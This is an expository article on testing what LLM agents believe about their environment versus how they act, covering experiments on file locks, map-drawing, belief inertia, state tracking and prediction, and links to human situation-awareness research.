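*Computation, Not Memory* compares an agent's answers with its actions in a file system containing three log files and a report. Each file is in a logs folder or an archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent must archive every unlocked log, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

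The opening message lists the state of every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file, and a notice gives the file's name but not the lock's new state. If the opening message lists a file as locked and one notice has named it since, the file is now unlocked. The agent can work this out from its transcript, which always contains every observation and command, or it can use a turn to check the file.

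The experimenters used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open-weight models that can either reason before each command or give the command directly. They counted a violation whenever the agent tried to move or delete a locked file in the logs folder. Without reasoning, 22.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts were violations. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3 percent, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2 percent without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8 percent with it.

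Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75 percent of episodes with reasoning and 44 percent without, so reasoning did not lower the rate by making the agent avoid the task. The agent did not neglect to check files when it answered without reasoning. It checked them about three times per episode, nearly twice as often as with reasoning.

### What the model answered about the locks

The experimenters also asked the model whether each file was locked, and compared the probabilities it gave to "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. They scored these answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

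| Last lock state given in the transcript | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, after reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, direct | Qwen3.5-9B, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still current | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Outdated | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.28 is well below chance, so Qwen3-8B's direct answers tended to follow the outdated value. Reasoning corrected many of them.

Stale beliefs like these account for few of the violations. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of these, the transcript had last described the file as locked, and no later notice named it. The model's answers were almost always right in such cases, so the agent would have scored nearly full marks on a freeze probe about the files it was about to mishandle.

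Qwen3.5-9B shows a different mismatch, because reasoning made its actions much safer but didn't improve its answers about outdated values. In 303 test cases where a lock had flipped once, the model moved files that were now locked 98 times without reasoning and 7 times with it. In matching cases where the flip had unlocked the file, it moved the file about as often with reasoning (12 times) as without (13). Reasoning seems to have made the model more cautious about these files without making it better at working out which ones it could move.

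### Giving the model the right answer

If violations happened only because the agent didn't know the state of the locks, an accurate list would prevent them. The experimenters tested this on 400 saved points in earlier runs, changing only the text that came just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
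| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Given the table, Qwen3-8B answered questions about the locks perfectly but still tried to move files that the table listed as locked. The table helped somewhat. Attempts on unlocked files rose from 22 to 69, because the model mostly stopped checking files and started moving them. But violations also rose, from 21 to 32, even though the rate per attempt fell, so whether the table seems to reduce violations depends on which measure a tester uses.

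The model's own reasoning worked much better, apparently because it connected the state of the locks to a plan. To test this, the experimenters made 114 pairs of transcripts for Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether the opening message listed one log file as locked. With the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, the model never moved the locked file. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases.

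The experimenters then changed only the explicit statements about that file's lock in the model's reasoning. This shifted the model's answers towards the new value, but changed whether the model moved the file in only one case. The action depended more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the statements about the lock.

### Where the answer and the action come from

Activation patching can show which parts of a prompt affect an output. The experimenters took a pair of transcripts that differed only in the opening lock state of one file. They ran the model on the "unlocked" version, but at one layer and one group of words they replaced its activations with those from the "locked" version. They then measured how much of the difference between the two versions this recovered:

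$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}.$$

Here $x$ is either the score for the answer "locked" or the log-probability of the command to move the file. The patched words carry the whole effect at that layer if $R$ is 1 and none of it if $R$ is 0. Both tests used the same transcript up to the last few words, which were either a question about the lock or a prompt for a command.

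In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, patching the history after the word that gave the lock state recovered up to 57 percent of the effect on the command, but at most 19 percent of the effect on the answer. Patching the words of the question recovered up to 72 percent of the effect on the answer. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern, with corresponding figures of 39, 6 and 75 percent.

A plausible explanation is that the model retrieves the lock state while it processes the question, but when it writes the command it relies more on information it has already spread through the transcript. If so, asking about a fact can trigger a retrieval that would not happen before an ordinary action. Some of the difference could also arise because the answer is one word and the command is longer.

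The same experiment shows the risk of relying on linear probes. In the later layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the lock state with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But patching only the component of the activations that the probe measured recovered at most 2 percent of the effect on the model's answer.

These figures may not apply to other agents. Both models are small and come from one developer, the environment has only four files, and the full history is always visible, so the results do not cover agents that work from summaries. Reasoning also helped the larger model less: it lowered the violation rate by 11.5 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, compared with 20.5 for Qwen3-8B. Today's leading models usually reason before acting and may connect facts to actions more reliably. A tester cannot assume this about a new agent, but can check it with the branches that a freeze probe already uses.

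### Four checks on a probe

1. Give the agent the same reasoning setting when it answers questions as when it works.
2. Compare its answers with what it does in branches without the question.
3. Correct a wrong belief and see whether the action changes.
4. Change what is at stake and see whether the answer stays the same.

If an agent normally reasons before acting but has to answer questions immediately, its answers will show stale beliefs that it would often have corrected before acting. If it reasons before answering but not before acting, it will look better informed than it is when it works. Even when the reasoning settings match, the agent may reason about the lock when asked about it and about something else when choosing a command. Reading the visible reasoning in branches where the question wasn't asked shows whether the agent brings up the lock on its own.

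To compare answers with actions, the tester needs to run branches with and without the question from each of many saved states. In the migration example, if the same belief drives the agent's answers and actions, then in states where it usually answers that billing is running on the old server, it should also usually deal with that copy before starting another. *Theory of Space* makes a similar but broader comparison between the accuracy of agents' maps and their task scores.

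One answer and one action per saved state are not enough, because a model's outputs vary even from the same state. Suppose the agent's chance of treating billing as running is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across the saved states, and that the same chance applies to its answers and its actions. With one answer and one action from each state, the expected correlation is 0.33. Averaging eight of each raises it to 0.80. A tester who sampled once could wrongly conclude that the answers were only weakly related to the actions.

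A high correlation does not prove that the belief causes the action. A clearly worded error message, for instance, could separately lead to correct answers and careful actions. The tester therefore also needs to change the belief, as researchers have done with agents in household tasks. In the migration example, they can start from a state where the agent wrongly answers that billing has stopped, and continue it in three sets of branches:

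| Message added to the branch | Branches that start a second copy (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| None | 40 of 50 |
| "Billing on old listens on port 8081." | 38 of 50 |
| "Billing on old is still running." | 5 of 50 |

The message about the port mentions billing without giving its status, so it controls for the effect of drawing attention to the service. In this example, the belief clearly affects the action. If the agent had still started a second copy in 38 branches after the correction, the tester would need to ask it again whether billing is running. A "no" would mean the agent had not accepted the correction, while a "yes" would mean it had accepted the correction but not acted on it, as Qwen3-8B did with the accurate table. The tester should also record other changes in behaviour, such as how often the agent checks, since the table affected those too.

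Changing the stakes helps to separate belief from caution. Suppose the agent read billing's database setting some time ago and says there is a 70 percent chance that it is unchanged. Rereading the setting takes one minute, and using the wrong database would take ten minutes to undo. If $p$ is the probability that the setting is unchanged, $c$ the cost of checking and $L$ the cost of a mistake, going ahead without checking makes sense only when

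$$(1 - p)L < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a check takes one minute and a mistake takes 10 minutes to undo, the agent should be more than 90 percent sure before it skips the check. If the mistake would take 100 minutes to undo, it should be more than 99 percent sure. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence and skips the check anyway is either acting on more confidence than it reports or not weighing the time a check takes against the time a mistake would take to undo.

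The agent should report the same probability in both versions, because the consequences of a mistake don't affect whether a colleague changed the setting. If it reports 95 percent when a mistake would be minor and 70 percent when it would be serious, its answers reflect caution as well as belief. The tester should then score only answers given under the same stakes as the task.

### The link between awareness and performance in people

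Researchers have studied the same question in people by comparing awareness scores with task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024, combined 265 effect sizes and found that people with better situation awareness tended to perform better, but the association was only moderate.

An earlier meta-analysis by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, across 678 effects from 77 papers. If both scores are normally distributed, about 58 percent of people with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The results varied widely, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual effects. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving situation awareness may not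 meaningfully improve performance.

Part of the reason the link isn't stronger may be that people can understand a situation and still choose badly or carry out a good decision poorly. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) strongly supports the concept but distinguishes it from decision, choice and action.

People can also do well without a detailed picture. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues point out in *State-of-Science* that well-practised tasks such as driving often need little new information. They also cite evidence that better mental representations tend to be more economical. An expert who remembers only what matters could therefore score lower than a novice on questions about details.

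Measurement error weakens the correlation further. If the true correlation were 0.50, and the awareness and performance scores had illustrative reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation would be $0.50 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.30.

All of these reasons could apply to agents, but branching lets a tester reduce the noise and correct a single belief while keeping everything else the same. With people, researchers mostly have to rely on correlations between scores.

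### Is "situation awareness" an explanation?

Some human factors researchers object to the concept of situation awareness itself. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepts it as a description of something worth studying but warns against treating it as a cause. If investigators say that a pilot flew into a mountain because of a loss of situation awareness, and their only evidence for the loss is the crash, the explanation is circular.

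*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) makes a related argument about concepts such as complacency, a common explanation for why people fail to monitor automated systems. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that these "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking the first into measurable parts, that they can't be proven false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend studying how people perform instead of inferring uncertain states of mind. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker extends the criticism to situation awareness, arguing that saying someone lost it means only that we now know more about the situation than they did then.

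Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), replies that the critics have misunderstood her model. For example, she answers the charge that it is static by pointing to its feedback loop, in which people gather information, act and take in the results.

The circularity objection is convincing against accident reports that infer a loss of awareness from the accident. It is weaker against a freeze probe, which compares answers with a separate record of the truth before anyone knows the outcome. A low score predicts trouble, and that prediction can be wrong. The prediction that correct beliefs lead to safe actions failed in the file-lock experiment when Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning.

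Testers can avoid the problem by naming the specific belief instead of the general concept. For example, other people can check the claim that "the agent believed billing had stopped, and rarely duplicated it when told it was still running", whereas "the agent duplicated billing because it lost situation awareness" doesn't explain the error.

Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to study performance is also useful, and setting traps is a way to follow it. But a tester may not be able to tell from performance alone what to fix. An agent that moves a locked file needs better information if it didn't know the file was locked, but a better way of choosing actions if it did.

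### Who or what is aware?

In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Neville Stanton and others objected to locating situation awareness in one person's head and proposed treating it as a property of a whole system of people and technology. On this view, situation awareness depends on whether the system as a whole uses the right knowledge at the right time, regardless of whether a person or a device holds it.

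Stanton and colleagues give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so its automated systems no longer had a correct airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not understand why it had disconnected or realize that the aircraft had stalled. A test of the pilots alone would miss the earlier failure, when the automated systems lost the correct airspeed.

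*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) makes the same reply to Dekker. It agrees that his criticism would be justified if situation awareness were only a way of finding the faulty person, but argues that systems, not people, lose awareness.

Endsley disagrees, arguing that objects are not aware of anything. She regards displays, reports and computers as sources of situation awareness. If a screen shows a warning that nobody has noticed, the operator does not have that information in any useful sense.

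For an agent that keeps its knowledge in files, the disagreement affects what a tester allows during a probe. Suppose compaction has removed the early part of the migration transcript, but the agent's notes file still records that billing uses port 8081 and database db1. Since then, a colleague has changed the database to db2. The agent's best possible answers depend on what it may consult:

| What the agent may use | Billing's port | Billing's database | What the test measures |
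|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Unknown | Unknown | What the model has in its current prompt |
| Transcript and notes | 8081 | db1, possibly outdated | The agent and its own records |
| Transcript, notes and live look-ups | 8081 | db2 | The agent, its records and its tools |

Testing only the transcript would make this agent seem ignorant of the port, although it could find the number in its notes whenever it needed it. But giving the agent credit for everything in its files would overrate it if it never opened them. Endsley would say that an agent is unaware of what is in a file it never opens, and Stanton and colleagues would in practice agree, because they define distributed awareness in terms of knowledge that is active and in use. Stanton and colleagues also recommend choosing the model of awareness to suit the problem. A tester choosing between two language models could keep the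 files and tools the same for both, but a test of whether an agent is ready for real work should include the files and tools it will actually have.

*Computation, Not Memory* provides some evidence on how written records affect an agent's actions, though its notes were in the prompt and not in separate files. Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning in two tests of 75 cases each. When the notes correctly recorded a file as locked, attempts to move the file fell from 19 to 3 if the notes were kept in the prompt. When the notes recorded a file as unlocked but it had since been locked, keeping them raised attempts from 10 to 31. The notes clearly influenced the agent, which supports including them in the test. But they became harmful when the agent did not combine them with later events, so a correct record does not guarantee that the agent's own picture is correct.

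When Qwen3-8B reasoned with its notes in the prompt, it still moved the newly locked file in 26 of 75 cases. The experimenters then labelled each notice with its place in the sequence of events and told the model that every notice described a separate event. Unsafe moves fell to 13, even though the labels did not reveal whether any file was locked. Part of the problem was therefore how the environment reported changes, which testing the model in isolation would have missed.

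A tester can find out how much an agent relies on a notes file by changing one entry in a branch and leaving the transcript and environment unchanged. If the agent follows the altered entry without checking it, the file influences its actions, so the tester should score the file's accuracy as well as the agent's answers.

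## Locating the fault

When an agent gives a wrong answer about a hidden fact, the tester needs to know where its picture went wrong before anyone can fix the error. A reminder to check will help an agent that never looked at a settings file, but not one that read the file and misunderstood it. Both may give the same wrong answer when paused and questioned. With saved runs, the tester can ask the agent the same question at earlier steps and see when the error appeared.

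### Five faults

The table shows how five common faults would appear in the migration example.

| Fault | Evidence for the right answer | Answer just after the evidence arrived | Answer at the pause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked | Not in the transcript, though a tool could have supplied it | – | Wrong | A colleague changes billing's database; the agent never rereads the settings and answers "db1" |
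| Misread | In the transcript | Wrong | Wrong | The settings list several ports, and the agent picks the wrong one |
| Lost later | In the transcript | Right | Wrong | The agent gives billing's port correctly at step 4 but not at step 60 |
| Failed to revise | In the transcript, contradicting what the agent believed | Same wrong answer as before | Wrong | The agent expects its stop command to work, and says billing has stopped despite the permission error |
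| Failed to project | All in the transcript | Right about the present | Wrong about the future | The agent knows what the clean-up job does and where the backup is, but doesn't expect the job to delete it |

The tester can work through them in this order:

1. If the query is about the future, add the correct present facts to a branch and ask again. If the forecast is still wrong, the agent failed to project. If it is now right, the agent was probably wrong about one of those facts, so apply the remaining steps to each of them.
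2. Replay the transcript up to the pause. If it never contained the evidence, the agent never looked.
3. Ask the query in a branch saved just after the evidence arrived. If the answer is right there, the agent lost the fact later.
4. If the answer is already wrong, show the evidence to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. If the copy also gets it wrong, the model misreads the evidence.
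5. If the copy gets it right, ask the query in a branch saved just before the evidence arrived. If the agent gives the same wrong answer there, it failed to revise. If it gives a different answer, something else in the transcript probably led it to misread the evidence.

A wrong answer can also help locate the fault. The latest time to start copying billing's data is 03:30, because the copy takes 30 minutes and the maintenance window now ends at 04:00. An agent that answers 02:30 has probably subtracted correctly but used the window's old end time, so its fault is in revising, not projecting. An agent that answers 03:35 may have used the 25 minutes that mail took.

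The tester should average several answers at each moment, as when comparing answers with actions. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly at every step. If the tester asks only once after the evidence arrives and once at the pause, the agent will appear to have lost the fact in 16 percent of runs.

### Looking around and drawing a map

*Theory of Space* separates several of these faults by asking an agent to draw a map after every step. The agent explores three connected rooms with four objects in each. It knows the objects' names but not their locations. It can turn, walk to an object it sees, or observe what is in front of it. It decides when to stop, within a limit of 20 steps.

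The experimenters made 100 layouts, each in a text and a vision version. The text version describes what the agent observes in words, such as "chair is front-left and near", while the vision version shows a picture. After exploring, the agent answers questions about the layout, such as where one object is relative to another or what it would see from a given position. Each version has 2,700 questions.

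To find out whether poor exploration caused the wrong answers, the experimenters also gave each model the log of a script that had explored the rooms thoroughly. The table shows average scores in percent.

| | Text, own exploration | Text, script's log | Vision, own exploration | Vision, script's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
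| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| Three people | 86.7 | – | 96.4 | – |

In the text version, GPT-5.2 lost about 10 points even with the script's log and another 18 when it explored by itself. Its main fault there seems to have been incomplete exploration, as it often went through a newly discovered door before it had finished looking around the room it was in. In the vision version, it lost 43 points with the script's log and only 11 more when it explored by itself, so most of its errors came from how it handled the pictures.

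The size of the gap depends on the script. The text log came from a script that kept exploring until it had determined the position of every object. With the log of a simpler script, which took about 9 steps, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 percent. It scored lower when exploring by itself, even though it took more steps (11.4). The gap also grew with the number of rooms, rising in the text version from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four.

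When working from pictures, people did much better than the models, but they did only moderately better when working from text. With drawing instruments such as protractors, people scored 99 percent in both versions. These are rough benchmarks, since the three people saw only five layouts per version.

### What the maps show

Each map lists the objects the agent has seen so far, with their coordinates and the direction each one faces. The agent also draws a local map of what is currently in view. Comparing the local map with the truth when an object first appears shows whether the agent read the observation correctly. The final map shows which details are still correct.

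| Score (percent) | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, vision | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position when first seen | 86.8 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 |
| Facing direction when first seen | 100 | 33.5 | 99.9 | 43.8 |
| Stability of position | 67.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Stability of facing direction | 96.7 | 65.4 | 90.8 | 61.8 |
| Correctness of the final map | 80.0 | 32.2 | 81.4 | 52.1 |

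The last row averages the scores for position, facing direction and the directions between pairs of objects. In the vision version, GPT-5.2 got the facing direction right for only a third of the objects when it first saw them, and guessing among the four directions would get a quarter right. It was clearly misreading the facing directions. It did much better on position at first, scoring 72.4 percent, but scored only 42.0 percent on the final map.

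The stability measure is meant to show whether the agent loses correct information it once had. At every step after an object appears, the agent scores 1 if its entry for that object is no worse than at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. The experimenters conclude from the low scores that later updates often overwrite correct information.

An entry that is wrong from the start and never changes gets full marks for stability, and random variation lowers the stability score even when the model is not getting less accurate overall. If a model redrew every position from scratch at each step, with the same typical error each time, about half of its new positions would be worse than the old ones, and it would score about 50 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 56.4 percent, not far above that. The drop in position accuracy from first sight to the final map is better evidence of loss, but it is not conclusive,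 because missing objects also lower position accuracy and a map of several rooms is harder to draw than a map of one view. A tester could ask for several maps at each step and check whether their average error grows.

The experimenters also tested whether the maps fairly measured the information the models had. When they gave the models the true map, scores on the questions rose to about 95 percent in both versions. The models could therefore use a correct map, and most of their errors came from building one. But they scored slightly lower when they had to write out their own map before answering than when they answered directly. The experimenters infer that the models have more information than they put on the map. Writing the map may instead introduce mistakes that the models then rely on.

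Agents with better maps tended to answer more questions correctly. After averaging five maps per case, the correlations were 0.42 in text and 0.57 in vision for GPT-5.2, and 0.47 in text and 0.65 in vision for Gemini 3 Pro. Map quality therefore accounts for roughly 17 to 42 percent of the variation in scores. The map is useful for finding faults, but a wrong entry does not prove that the agent would get a question about that object wrong.

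The experimenters also used the maps to test whether an agent knows what it hasn't looked at. They marked points on an empty floor plan and asked which ones the agent had not yet observed. In text, GPT-5.2 scored 64.5 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 79.2 percent on a measure that penalises both missed points and false alarms. GPT-5.2's lower score fits its tendency to stop exploring too early.

### When objects have moved

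After the agent finished exploring, the experimenters covertly moved or turned four of the objects. The agent kept its transcript and had to explore again to find out what had changed. In text, both models found nearly all the changes. In vision, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0 percent at identifying moved objects and only 14.3 percent for turned ones. It also took about six more steps after seeing the last changed object, compared with about half a step in text.

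The experimenters then measured belief inertia, the tendency to keep an old belief after seeing evidence against it. For an object that has moved, imagine two arrows starting at its true new position. One points to where the agent used to think the object was, and the other to where it thinks the object is now. If the agent's remaining error is a pull towards the old belief, the arrows point the same way. The score is

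$$s = \cos\theta \cdot e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows and $d$ is the distance between the old and new beliefs. The scale $\sigma$ is the agent's typical position error for objects that did not move. The second factor shrinks the score when the agent has moved its belief a long way from the old position. If the agent's errors point in random directions, the average score is about zero.

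Suppose a lamp moves four squares east and $\sigma$ is one square. An agent that shifts its belief by only one square scores 0.61. One that shifts it by three squares scores 0.01, and one that puts the lamp one square north of its new position scores 0.

For objects that have turned, inertia is simply the percentage for which the agent reports the same direction as before.

| Inertia (percent) | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, vision | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, vision |
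|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 12.5 | 34.7 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| Facing direction | 5.5 | 68.9 | 7.9 | 51.1 |

Misreading probably accounts for a good deal of the 68.9 percent. GPT-5.2 had trouble seeing which way objects faced, and a model that gave every object the same default direction would score 100 percent on this measure even if memory had no effect on its answers. As a control, the tester could show the new pictures to a copy of the model that never saw the old ones, and count how often its answers match the agent's old beliefs. Only the part of the agent's score above that rate would be inertia. The position scores are more convincing evidence of inertia, because GPT-5.2 could locate objects fairly well.

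### Before the action, after it and after the result

*Seeing Isn't Believing* follows a single belief through one step of a task. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The experimenters collected 100 cases in which an agent's next piece of reasoning ignored what it had just observed. For example, an agent might see a knife on a countertop and then write that it still needed to find a knife. The cases came from two kinds of agent, one trained on examples of successful runs and the other by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

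For each case, the experimenters wrote a yes/no question about the neglected fact. Instead of collecting written answers, they read the raw scores, or logits, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. They then subtracted the model's bias towards "yes":

$$\beta = [\ell_{\text{yes}}(h) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h)] - [\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing)].$$

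Here $\ell$ is the logit, $h$ is the agent's history and $\varnothing$ is an empty history. The sign of $\beta$ is reversed if the right answer is "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief.

The corrected value, $\beta$, shows which way the history has pushed the model, which may differ from the model's answer. Suppose the logits favour "yes" by 2 with no history and by 0.5 with the real one. The model would still answer "yes", but $\beta$ is −1.5, which counts as "no". In 100 sampled cases, the experimenters compared the corrected answers with what the agent wrote next. The two matched 96 percent of the time when the agent's reasoning implied "no" and 92 percent when it implied "yes".

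They took the measurement at three moments:

| Moment | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Close to neutral |
| After the action, before its result | Strongly wrong |
| After the result | Slightly better, but still wrong |

The wrong belief therefore appeared before the agent saw the result. The agent seems to have formed an expectation of what its action would do and kept it when the observation contradicted it. If it had only misread the observation, the error should have first appeared in the third measurement. The wrong belief in the third measurement is less informative on its own, because the experimenters chose cases in which the agent ignored the observation. For the same reason, the 100 cases do not show how often belief inertia occurs.

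The length of the transcript was not the main cause. When the experimenters cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the neglected observation, the problem remained in 95 percent of the cases.

The experimenters then added a description of the true state to the end of the history. The agents' average belief became correct, and their success rate on these cases rose markedly. This suggests the wrong belief was causing the failures and these agents could act on a correct one. However, the description could have helped partly by repeating information in a prominent place or by including other useful facts. To check this, a tester could add a copy of the neglected observation to one set of branches and a true but irrelevant description to another.

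### Putting glimpses together

An agent may read every observation correctly and still fail to combine them. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more recent models. The agent viewed handwritten digits from MNIST, a classic image collection, through a small square window. It moved the window around until it was ready to name the digit, or two digits side by side in the harder version. The models had little trouble when they saw the whole picture. Claude Opus 5, for example, named both digits correctly 91 percent of the time. With the window, no model in the standard set-up named both correctly in more than 47 percent of its 100 attempts.

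To find the reason, Toh and colleagues pasted the glimpses an agent had collected into their correct places on one canvas and asked the same model to name the digits. The canvas contains only what the agent chose to look at, so any improvement comes from assembling the pieces. The table shows the results for two digits when the agent could see only its current glimpse and its written notes.

| Model | Whole picture | Agent's glimpses, assembled | Agent's notes and current glimpse | Share of the digits' strokes seen |
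|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 69% | 18% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 67% | 13% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 51% | 6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 6% | 0% | 43% |

Both agents did badly when working from their notes. Claude Opus 5 usually looked in enough places and mainly needs a better way to combine what it sees. Assembling its glimpses raised its score by 54 points, while seeing the rest of the picture would have added only 24. GPT-5.6 Sol needs to look further before answering. It had seen less than half of the strokes, so assembling its glimpses hardly helped.

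Written notes record shapes poorly, so some of Claude Opus 5's gain comes from recovering details that the notes left out. In another set-up, the agent could still see all its earlier glimpses. Assembling them for the model raised Claude Opus 5's score from 13 to 36 percent, so it also had trouble combining images it could still see.

The runs also contained clear examples of other faults. Agents that kept notes made 1,600 attempts at two digits and gave only one digit in 323 of them. In 238 of those 323, the agent had never seen any part of the other digit. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely made this mistake but was slow to revise its beliefs. In 17 of 39 cases that Toh and colleagues examined, it kept a wrong belief about a digit, and in 15 of those 17 the error remained in its final answer.

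Giving Gemini 3.7 Flash tools for writing and running code raised its score on two digits to 63 percent. It wrote programs to stitch the glimpses together and looked around for longer. In 92 of the 100 attempts it saw at least three quarters of both digits, but it got 32 of these wrong. Most of its errors came from misreading the assembled picture.

### Many updates in a row

An agent can also go wrong by losing track of a series of changes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) described a simple situation to language models, listed up to ten changes and asked about the result. In one task, three people stood in a line and swapped places. In the others, they swapped objects or pressed light switches. Each test used 50 sequences of changes.

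With no changes, nearly all the models answered almost perfectly, so the questions themselves were not too hard for them. On the line task, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 54 percent after one swap and 48 percent after two, about the same as guessing. Llama 3 70B also fell to about chance after two swaps when it answered directly, but it still got 84 percent right after ten when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. All these models are old, and a test with ten simple updates would be too easy to distinguish between current ones.

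The design is still useful because the descriptions were only a few lines long, so the weaker models had all the text in view and failed at applying the changes. In a longer task, a tester can distinguish trouble updating from losing the fact by independently varying the number of changes and the amount of unrelated work. The agent has trouble updating if accuracy falls as the number of changes increases, and is losing the fact if accuracy falls as the amount of unrelated work increases.

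Small errors add up over many updates. Suppose a fact has two possible values, each update reverses it, and the agent mishandles each update with probability $e$. Two mistakes cancel out, so its accuracy after $n$ updates is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2e)^n}{2}.$$

An agent that mishandles 5 percent of updates is right 95 percent of the time after one update but only 67 percent after ten. An agent that ignores every update is always wrong after an odd number of updates and always right after an even number.

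The choice of question also matters. When Rezaee and colleagues lengthened the line from three people to five, scores did not fall. They suggest that more of the questions were then about two people whose order had not changed, so a model could answer from the starting positions. They therefore also tested a set of questions whose answers had all changed since the start.

### Predicting what comes next

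Researchers have tested projection in agents much less than perception and comprehension. In a few studies from 2026, agents predict the results of their own actions. Most of this work is meant to make agents better at their tasks, and it measures the accuracy of their predictions only incidentally.

The most careful test is in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), which used 1,590 decision points from ALFWorld, each with four candidate actions. For each action, a model predicted what it would see next, and the simulator then showed what would have happened. At least one of the four actions was always impossible, such as taking an object from a place the agent had already left. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, predicted success for 86 percent of the actions that failed.

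Chen and Chen also tested whether the predictions helped the model choose the best action:

| What the model read about each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the action | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Its own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result, without newly revealed objects | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| The full true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

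The models' own predictions made almost no difference to accuracy, while the true results raised it by 8 to 11 points. Part of that gap shouldn't count as poor projection, because an agent usually can't know what is in a drawer it has never opened. The third row leaves out such discoveries and keeps only whether and how the action worked. With those results, perfect projection would have raised accuracy by about 2.5 points for the two larger models and about 7 for the smallest.

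Making predictions raised the task completion rate, even though many of the predictions were wrong. Qwen3.8 27B completed 90.3 percent of tasks when it wrote a prediction for each possible action and 81.3 percent when it did not. But the objects it was looking for were where it predicted only 32 percent of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place produced two thirds of the gain. A higher success rate with predictions therefore does not show that an agent predicts well.

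For software agents, the closest evidence comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which compares explicit predictions in a model's reasoning with what the computer returned during runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The predictions were right 69.9 percent of the time before the model was trained to predict the results of actions, and 78.3 percent afterward. These figures cover only the steps where the model made a prediction, so its accuracy on all commands could be higher or lower. Training may also have changed which results it predicted.

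A test of projection also has to make the agent commit to a prediction before the result enters its prompt. To reduce belief inertia, *Seeing Isn't Believing* proposes asking the agent what it expected to see, but the new observation is already in the prompt by then. This may help the agent notice a surprise, but it does not measure projection.

Predictions in free text are also hard to score. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), human judges checked whether each prediction contained everything important for the task, and fewer predictions passed this check than passed the automatic scoring. *EvoBelief* separately scores whether the agent correctly predicted that an action would work and whether it correctly predicted what would change. One example shows why the first score matters. An agent holding a mug predicted that it could cool the mug with a fridge across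 the room. Nothing happened, and the agent did not recover before reaching its limit of 50 decisions.

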